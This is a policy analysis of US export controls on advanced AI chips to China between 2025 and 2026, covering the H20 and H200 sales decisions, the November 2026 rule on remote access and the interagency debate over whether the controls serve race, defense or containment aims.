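Between July 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration relaxed three controls on chip technology for China. The terms a government accepts for lifting a control are evidence of how much it values that control. If the race account is right, officials would refuse any offer. If the defense account is right, they would give up only obsolete chips. If the containment account is right, they would sell chips only to keep China dependent.

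### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under Biden's 2023 limits. Buchanan (2025), in *America Will Come to Regret Selling A.I. Chips to China*, explained that the chip mattered more than its low processing score suggests because it has a lot of high-bandwidth memory, which makes it better than the H100 at inference (running a trained model). Buchanan had been Biden's AI adviser and by 2025 was advising AI companies, including Anthropic.

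In April 2025 the administration began requiring a license for H20 exports to China, and in July it said it would allow sales again. In August it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell such chips there in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump in person, and Trump called the H20 "obsolete."

The deal produced little money. Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s if "geopolitical" issues were resolved (Fortune, 2025), which would have earned the government $300 million to $750 million. But officials were slow to write the arrangement into regulation, and some early licenses let Nvidia ship without paying. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets* (2025) reported that the company's data-center chip sales in China were "essentially nil" in the quarter that ended in October.

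Beijing had told companies not to buy the chip. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes this partly to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remark on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack."

An unnamed Trump official told The Wire China that the administration had still "controlled a chip that was previously uncontrolled." Selling an H20 in China did now require a license, which it had not under Biden. The administration had reversed its own four-month-old ban, so the episode is weak evidence of how it valued the controls it had inherited.

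### Design software and rare earths

American companies are among the main suppliers of the software engineers use to lay out the billions of transistors on a modern chip. In May 2025 the administration restricted sales of this software to China in retaliation for Beijing's suspension of exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them. It lifted the restriction in July, after Beijing agreed to resume some of those exports.

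This restriction is the clearest case of the chip controls being used as economic leverage, because officials imposed it to get something and dropped it when they got what they wanted. According to The Wire China, BIS staff took no part in drafting the restriction.

Matt Axelrod, who led export enforcement under Biden, saw a break with past policy. He told The Wire China that China had long claimed Washington used export controls for economic leverage, and that "the U.S. has consistently made the case that's not true." That denial supported Washington's request that Japan and the Netherlands give up sales for the sake of shared security, and its argument to the World Trade Organization that its security judgments were beyond review. Both the request and the argument are harder to defend once Washington has traded a control for minerals.

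Axelrod described what the government used to say, which doesn't prove that it was true. The software deal confirms the Chinese charge for one control in 2025, but it doesn't show that the charge was correct in 2022, when American officials were not offering to lift the chip controls in exchange for anything.

### The H200 decision

On December 8, 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The H20 was below the limits Biden's officials had set, but the H200 scores 15,832 under BIS's formula, more than three times the 4,800 limit and nearly seven times the H20's score.

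A rule BIS published in January 2026 offered case-by-case review for chips that scored below 21,000 and had less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. AMD's MI325X, which BIS named alongside the H200, scores about 20,900. BIS evidently set the new thresholds to make particular products eligible, just as it had set the 2022 thresholds to restrict the A100.

Sellers had to certify that exports would not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers. Their shipments of each product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what they had shipped to customers in the United States. Buyers had to screen anyone using the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment.

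BIS wrote that the conditions would help ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States." It still cited the need for technological superiority, but keeping China from surpassing the United States was a much weaker goal than Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible."

The decision looks more like the old "n minus 2" practice. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained off-limits to China. By November 2026 Nvidia had shipped Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, so a Chinese company receiving an H200 that autumn was two generations behind. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology." A limit that moves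 with the technology fits the original form of the defense account, though not the version Biden's officials adopted.

Trump also wanted 25 percent of each sale. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the administration collected the money as an import tariff. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes a 25 percent duty, effective January 15, on certain chips brought into the United States but not meant for use there. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS kept its presumption of denial for shipments to China directly from abroad. Nvidia therefore had to bring the chips through the United States for testing, and they incurred the tariff on entry. Brookings notes that some commentators still consider this an illegal fee for a license.

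### How many H200s reached China

No transfers had taken place by late February 2026, according to Brookings. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. The same month, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia still forecast no data-center revenue from China.

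The later figures come from two Reuters reports published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) and *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

| Measure | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies that Washington approved | 10 | Earlier Reuters reporting |
| Chips that Beijing might admit in total | Fewer than 200,000 | A July report by The Information |
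| Chips obtained by several large internet companies | About 10,000 each | One unnamed person |
| Chips waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Two unnamed people |
| Nvidia's licensed sales to China, quarter ending October 25 | $2.4 billion | Nvidia's earnings call |

Neither government has published how many chips were licensed. If all ten companies had the allowance James reported, Washington licensed as many as a million. Known deliveries to the mainland are much smaller, probably tens of thousands, plus small quantities that arrived through intermediaries.

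Nvidia's sales figure is hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile. Assuming a price of $25,000 to $35,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 70,000 to 100,000 H200s, far fewer than the reported 600,000. Nvidia may not have counted most of the stored chips as sold, or the stockpile estimate may be too high.

On November 17, 2026, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason. For most of the year, Beijing probably did more than Washington to keep H200s out of China, because it had been withholding approval for large imports.

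### Why the administration wanted the sales

According to ArentFox Schiff, Trump said the H200 policy would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. But the revenue was too small to be a convincing main motive. Twenty-five percent of $2.4 billion in sales is $600 million, a trivial sum for the federal government, and those sales were about 2 percent of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue that quarter.

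Officials also argued that selling chips would hurt Chinese chipmakers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Trump's team expected Nvidia to draw customers away from Chinese suppliers, depriving those suppliers of the revenue and experience they needed to improve. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) supports the sales for similar reasons but objects to the 25 percent fee because it makes American chips less competitive. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* likewise warns that cutting off American chips pushes China to develop its own.

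This reasoning fits the containment account. It also resembles the argument that Treasury officials made and lost under Biden, although they mainly wanted leverage for future negotiations over AI.

The argument depends on how many chips China can make, and Trump's officials disagreed about that. Lutnick told Congress in June 2025 that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed. If so, Huawei could sell every chip it made, and most Nvidia imports would add to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, criticized Biden's rules for assuming that China couldn't produce enough chips to export. If Sacks was right, the plan to take sales from Chinese chipmakers makes more sense.

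Chip sales also required Beijing's cooperation. In January, Sacks was already complaining that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Chinese officials wanted companies to use domestic processors for inference, which guaranteed Chinese chipmakers some customers. But Beijing didn't reject all American hardware. Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million weaker Nvidia graphics cards that comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion.

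Trump's officials also spoke of a race, and the administration called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race." But Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, wrote that "Winning the AI race = market share," according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025). Officials who want market share have a reason to sell chips, whereas a race to AGI would be a reason to withhold them. Talk of a race is therefore poor evidence for the race account unless the speaker explains what the winner gets.

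### The objections

Jake Sullivan told the New York Times that the H200 decision was "nuts" and said the United States was giving away its advantage. He had earlier told The Wire China that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation."

Former officials from both parties agreed that chip controls should not be treated as a trade matter. Li (2025), in *National Security Experts Urge Lutnick to Stop Sales of Nvidia AI Chips*, quotes a July 2025 letter that asked Lutnick to keep the H20 ban and said, "This is not a question of trade." Buchanan and Pottinger (2025), in *Trump Is Doubling Down on His Disastrous A.I. Chip Policy*, argued that American security should never have a price. Pottinger had served in Trump's first administration.

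Buchanan and Pottinger estimated that China would produce only 1 to 3 percent as much computing power as American companies. Huawei did not expect to match the H200 before the end of 2027. They pointed out that China had imported Western solar and telecommunications technology until it could make its own, then cut out the foreign suppliers. They thought it would do the same with chips.

Their main worry was that China would use the chips against American troops and intelligence officers, and they didn't mention AGI. This is some evidence for the defense account, since Buchanan helped plan the 2022 controls. But he was writing for newspaper readers, who would find soldiers a more familiar concern than AGI.

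Buchanan's July essay is also hard to reconcile with the claim that security is not negotiable. He called control of the computing supply America's "greatest point of leverage" in AI and complained that Washington had apparently received nothing in return for the H20. He may have meant leverage over China's AI development, not bargaining power in a trade deal. Still, an official can value a control for security reasons and also want a good return for it if others decide to give it up.

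### Fewer people making the decisions

In April 2025 Trump fired David Feith, the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, after a meeting with the far-right activist Laura Loomer. The administration later closed his directorate, which had led the work on export controls under Biden, and replaced it with a team for supply-chain security. In July the State Department closed the office that helped coordinate its chip and AI policy.

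BIS lost at least 30 percent of its export policy and licensing staff to government cuts and resignations, according to The Wire China. Kessler had limited access to Lutnick. A former State Department official said that decisions on AI had become concentrated among a few people, particularly Lutnick and Sacks. Another former official compared the situation to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists."

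Many of these accounts come from people who had left the government or lost influence, and a State Department spokesperson said the changes had streamlined decisions. But the software control, which bypassed BIS staff, and the speed of the H200 decision both support these accounts. BIS published the H200 rule only five weeks after Trump's announcement.

The staff losses also unintentionally tightened the controls. License approvals nearly stopped, which left tens of thousands of applications waiting and deprived Chinese companies of chips and tools. What China received in mid-2025 therefore makes the administration's aims look stricter than they were.

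When only a few people make a decision, it reveals more about their own priorities and less about the whole government's. In 2022 the NSC had to win over several departments, each of which could have had its own reasons for agreeing. In 2025 Huang had to persuade almost no one but the president, who had suggested as early as 2019 that Huawei might be part of a trade deal. The momentum account correctly predicts that willingness to trade will depend on who is in charge. But the H200 decision also shows that a president can easily reverse rules built up over years, which counts against the idea that the rules had their own momentum.

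### What the bargains reveal about 2022

Trump's bargains over chip sales can't show why Biden's officials restricted exports, because different people made the two sets of decisions. Dean Ball's dismissal of the military rationale can't show this either, for the same reason. Trump may have sold access to chips because he thought Biden was wrong about the danger, or because he cared more about something else.

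Even in Trump's case, willingness to trade away an export control doesn't prove that the control's purpose was economic. Estevez opposed the H200 sales, but he told The Wire China that governments do trade security measures. "That's how arms control works," he said, with each side giving up something it considers important to its security for the sake of a greater deal.

His comparison to arms control fits the software deal reasonably well. Rare-earth magnets go into missiles and aircraft as well as cars, so Washington gave up one control to regain supplies that its own military needed. The comparison fits the chip sales less well, because a country in an arms control deal gives up weapons in return for limits on its rival, and a share of Nvidia's proceeds does not limit China's forces.

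The administration also refused to trade away the controls on Blackwell chips and most chipmaking equipment, and in November 2026 it tightened the rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies. Trump had said in August 2025 that he might allow a Blackwell chip with 30 to 50 percent less performance. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, calculated that even a 50 percent cut would leave Nvidia's B300 ahead of the H100. Saif Khan said that unlimited sales of such a chip would amount to "canceling the chip control policy."

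The best evidence from this period about the motives for the 2022 controls is the reaction of the officials who designed them. Sullivan, Khan and Estevez opposed the chip sales themselves. If they had designed the controls as leverage, they should have argued mostly about what the United States got in return. Estevez recalled that after leaving office, he and his colleagues met at Stanford to review their work on AI and ranked a relaxation of the controls by Trump among the greatest risks. Their opposition makes a leverage motive less likely, but it doesn't help distinguish the race account from the defense account, because both predict it.

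### Does the case for strict controls depend on superintelligence?

In a January 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, Sullivan and Tal Feldman argued that many decisions about export controls depend on how close superintelligence is, or AI that far surpasses people at all intellectual work. If superintelligence is achievable and China is racing toward it, they wrote, Washington should tighten the controls "to the limits of enforceability."

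In February the Brookings commentary accepted that link but drew the opposite conclusion. It argued that delaying China by a few years could give the United States a permanent advantage if superintelligence were near and required the best American chips. But AI progress seemed to have "hit a wall," it said, so strict controls would mainly cost American companies sales and help Chinese chipmakers replace them.

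AI models improved greatly during 2026, especially in mathematics and software, so nobody can reasonably defend selling the H200 on the ground that progress has stalled. The improvement makes early superintelligence more likely than Brookings assumed, though not certain, since progress could still slow down. By the reasoning in the Brookings commentary, this strengthens the case for strict controls.

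The conditional is only half right, because the controls may also have ordinary military benefits. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence arrives while the controls are still holding China back, *B* the benefit of getting there first, *M* the ordinary military benefit of the controls, and *C* the harm from lost sales and faster Chinese chipmaking. Strict controls are worthwhile if *pB* + *M* is greater than *C*. Suppose *B* is 100 and *C* is 10. If *M* is zero, *p* must exceed 10 percent. If *M* is 6, *p* must exceed only 4 percent, and if *M* is more than 10, the controls are worthwhile even if superintelligence never arrives. Brookings gives little weight to *M*, on which Estevez based his whole argument.

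All the benefits also depend on whether the controls work. Brookings noted that the Chinese company Zhipu had built a capable coding model entirely on domestic chips. But Reuters reported that by the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. Chinese buyers would hardly pay that much if domestic chips met their needs, although Beijing's import restrictions contributed to the shortage.

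The commentary is weaker as a historical account. It attributes the October 2023 update and the diffusion rule to the belief that superintelligence was close, but cites no official or document. For 2022 it relies on the historian Chris Miller, who says the NSC had concluded that advanced chips "would drive progress in artificial intelligence." By that account, the NSC expected scaling to improve AI, which does not require a belief in superintelligence.

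Comparing AI forecasts with chip sales is more useful for judging why Trump's officials restricted chips. If they had feared losing a race to superintelligence, they should have reconsidered selling the H200 to China as AI improved during 2026. Instead, Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, and the chips began to arrive in August.

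## The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

While the Trump administration was licensing H200s for sale to China, Chinese companies could rent stronger chips in other countries without a license. Since October 2023 BIS had required licenses for sales to Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world, but a data center in Malaysia could buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers. On November 16, 2026, the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping, BIS moved to end this.

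### What the rule does

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a license to send advanced AI chips to any data center that the seller knows will supply "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau, or other countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means a combined processing score above 12 million, which is about 760 H200s. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several linked sites, because BIS counts those sites together. Data centers that already served such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

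The limit is much lower than one based on the needs of frontier training would have been. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which together score about 32 million, and leading American labs use clusters more than a hundred times larger than 760 chips. But a low limit makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from many small rentals, and BIS said it wanted to restrict the running of advanced models as well as their training.

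BIS also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the sellers report the shipments. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter export controls.

BIS also tightened its January 2025 rule on chip factories and packaging companies. These companies now have fewer ways to show that a chip is not a restricted AI chip when its designer is from a country to which exporting such chips requires a license. The November 2026 rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. Officials worried mainly about a race to AGI would have had a reason to keep those controls, since a rival with the weights of the best American model would not need to train its own.

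### The stated reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the rule would make it harder for Chinese companies to train "advanced SI models." The administration uses "SI," short for "super intelligence," as its name for AI in general, so the phrase does not show that officials expected superintelligence. The bureau said such models could support military and intelligence work, including weapons of mass destruction, better conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Neither the rule's summary nor the opening of its background section mentions recursive self-improvement or an advantage for the first country to reach AGI.

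These are mostly the reasons BIS gave in 2023, and they fit the defense account. The bureau also called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls," which is close to what the momentum account predicts.

A more revealing exemption lets data centers supply computing power without a license for "commercial recommender systems," the software that chooses products for online shoppers and posts for social media users. BIS wrote that these "do not pose the same national security threat." Online retail and social media are among the largest parts of China's technology industry, so a government trying to hold back China's economy would probably not let them keep renting the best chips. The exemption is therefore evidence against the containment account, at least for this rule. It doesn't help decide between the race and defense accounts, because officials would have no reason to worry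 about shopping recommendations under either one.

### Why November?

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the controversy over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers. American officials suspected Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China and suspected the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang has said he did not believe either suspicion was true, and a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

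The controversy can't have prompted officials to start writing the rule, though. The House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access in January 2026, and that month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required companies applying to export H200s to list remote users headquartered in China. In May, BIS (2026) clarified that the older license requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad still applied, despite its decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported in late August, more than two months before the midterm elections, that officials were drafting a rule.

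The elections and the controversy may have determined when officials finished the rule. Democrats won control of Congress on November 3, and Morrison Foerster describes predictions of intense congressional oversight of chip exports. Megaspeed became a scandal within a week of the vote. Around November 12, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The momentum account predicts this timing, with a rule following a loophole and an embarrassment.

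Megaspeed's history also shows why the loophole mattered. According to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a Singapore-based owner took over Megaspeed in November 2023, three weeks after BIS tightened the rules on Chinese-owned firms. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from Alibaba and bought billions of dollars of chips. McGuire was one of the Biden officials who planned the original controls, so he has an interest in attributing their failure to poor enforcement.

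The rule's timing is harder to explain, because officials who wanted only a calm Trump–Xi summit would have waited until after it. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that, on the day of the rule, Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce listed the company only on November 23, after Trump had returned. Officials might have issued the rule before the meeting to have something to trade away, as they had done with chip-design software. But on November 20 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing the restriction on remote access as an achievement.

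### Treasury's new role

In 2022, Treasury objected to strict chip controls more than any other department. But BIS itself says that Treasury and the NSC wrote and directed the November 2026 rule. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, calls this "Bessent's Commerce coup" and describes the rule as the biggest technology control of Trump's second term.

Bessent had been criticizing Commerce in public. In *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, Lotz (2026) reports that Bessent said Treasury, State, the US Trade Representative and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but "Commerce has the pen," and that people would have to ask Commerce about its internal processes. Treasury and the NSC controlled the drafting of the November rule.

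Treasury had also taken a harder line before the Megaspeed controversy. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* describes a rule the department proposed on October 22 to limit American investment in Chinese technology. Congress had required a rule, but Treasury's was much broader than Rhodium Group expected. It would ban investment in any covered Chinese AI system, whatever its purpose or computing power, and in much of biotechnology. The ban on biotechnology investment has little to do with a race to AGI and fits the containment account better than anything in the November chip rule does.

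Yet Bessent doesn't favor every restriction. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he said in an interview after the Asia trip, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Associated Press' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that he was talking about sales of older Nvidia chips. His view on those sales is close to that of the Treasury officials of 2022, who wanted to keep selling to China.

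The table compares the positions that officials and researchers have reported for each department.

| Body | Strict chip controls in 2022 | Megaspeed and remote access in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSC | For | Directed the rule with Treasury |
| Defense/War | For | Wanted Megaspeed listed |
| State | For | Wanted Megaspeed listed |
| Commerce | Cautious | Reportedly delayed the listing |
| US Trade Representative | Cautious | Wanted Megaspeed listed |
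| Treasury | Most opposed | Wrote the rule with the NSC |

Fixed agency interests can explain the first four, though the NSC is a doubtful case because Trump had closed the directorate that led its work on chips under Biden. The Trade Representative's apparent change is small, since listing one company suspected of diverting chips is much milder than the 2022 rule. Treasury is the real exception, because it is responsible for financial markets and economic relations under any president, yet that responsibility led to caution under Janet Yellen but not under Bessent.

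Yellen's officials had wanted China to stay dependent on American technology, but by 2026 Beijing was also turning away the chips that Washington offered. That may have persuaded Treasury that dependence was no longer worth protecting, though Bessent's rivalry with Lutnick is another plausible reason for the department's shift. Bargaining between departments helps explain who wrote the rule and why the Megaspeed listing stalled, but explaining what the winners wanted also requires some account of what particular officials believed.

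### Would a lead in computing power be decisive?

Rhodium Group treats recursive self-improvement as central to the debate over where the controls should go next. AI companies have used AI for years to write code and make their chips run more efficiently. Rhodium Group uses "full" recursive self-improvement to mean that models would build their successors without human help, which it says is not yet possible but may be getting close.

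Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls argue that the United States has only a short time to use its lead in computing power. If full recursive self-improvement is months away and the first country to achieve it gains a decisive advantage, even a brief delay in tightening the controls could allow China to achieve it first.

They also have an argument that doesn't depend on wanting to win quickly. If self-improving AI is dangerous enough that governments should slow its development, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Strict export controls would then allow more time for caution. An official who accepted this argument would support the same restrictions as one who wanted to race ahead, so support for strict controls doesn't by itself show that an official wants to race.

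Huang and others who share his view expect recursive self-improvement to be another step in the normal development of AI. They argue that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and waste an opportunity to keep China dependent on American computing power.

They disagree about how much a year's delay is worth. Suppose the computing power available to Chinese companies doubles every year. If they have a sixth of what the United States has today, they will need about 2.6 years to reach the current American level. With a twelfth, they will need about 3.6 years, so doubling the gap adds one year to the delay. If self-improving AI could turn that year into a permanent lead, almost any loss of sales would be worth accepting. If progress is gradual, the United States gains a year of somewhat better AI and has to weigh that against lost revenue and stronger Chinese chipmakers.

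### Rhodium Group's scenarios

Rhodium Group estimated how two policies would affect the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. In the first, Trump makes deals with Beijing and channels Chinese renting through large American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress withdraw the H200 licenses and enforce controls on remote access and smuggling.

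| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 to 1 (the peak) | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1, up from 6 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

For the same growth in Chinese production, strict enforcement always leaves the United States with a larger lead. But Huang's side argues that the policy affects production. If strict controls led China to expand quickly while deals kept its industry small, the gap in 2030 would be 5 to 1 under either policy, though strict controls would still produce a much larger lead in 2027. People who expect a decisive breakthrough within a year or two therefore have a good reason to prefer strict controls even if they accept Huang's prediction about Chinese industry, while those who expect gradual progress have much less reason to.

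Rhodium Group thinks the most likely result is a muddle between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology advisers will keep Washington from committing to either. It thinks both policies require closing the routes for smuggling and unregulated renting, so the November rule is compatible with either one. BIS reviews the new license applications case by case, so officials could refuse nearly all of them or approve those that send Chinese customers to American cloud companies.

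That flexibility is hard to reconcile with the race account. An official who thought a decisive breakthrough was months away would have wanted a presumption of denial, which BIS has used for advanced chips since 2022.

### Did the race argument move the decision?

Politicians used the language of a race. On the day of the rule, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). But Nvidia uses the same language to argue for sales. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that "America must win the global AI competition" and that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He added that the United States should always get the best chips first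 and be able to buy more of them than any other country.

Huang, who had by then returned as Nvidia's chief executive, told the committee he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that the company often couldn't identify the final users because they weren't its customers. He also defended selling older chips abroad if the government allowed it, which Senator Katie Britt, a Republican, called "totally unacceptable" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). McGuire complained that Huang did not say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, which McGuire considered the most important number for judging the damage.

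The White House told Newsweek that the most advanced chips must go to American AI companies and "not Chinese shell companies," and that this was nothing new. A few days earlier, Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, had said that Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Hassett was promising to respond to evasion, whereas someone who feared losing a race to self-improving AI would want tighter controls whether or not investigators found smuggled chips.

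Bessent's satisfaction with the existing restrictions supports the same conclusion, since the government had not withdrawn its H200 licenses. Rhodium Group's account of how the rule came about lists the elections, the Megaspeed revelations and the struggle between Treasury and Commerce. Rhodium uses recursive self-improvement to explain what is at stake in the next decisions.

The race argument therefore seems to have featured more in the debate around the November decision than in the decision itself. It may have mattered more than the public record shows, because the rule targets the training of advanced models, and officials at Treasury or the NSC could have had self-improving AI in mind when they started drafting it. Their internal papers would be much better evidence than anything senators or executives have said.

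Congress may not give the administration much longer to decide. McGuire expects it to pass two bills by the end of the year. One would write the restrictions on Nvidia's Blackwell chips into law for at least 18 months, and the other would ban sales to China of ASML's most advanced machines from the generation before EUV. The Banking Committee has also called Lutnick to testify on December 17 and authorized a subpoena in case he refuses. He could explain why Commerce took months to list Megaspeed, and whether Trump was right that it delayed because of China's likely reaction.
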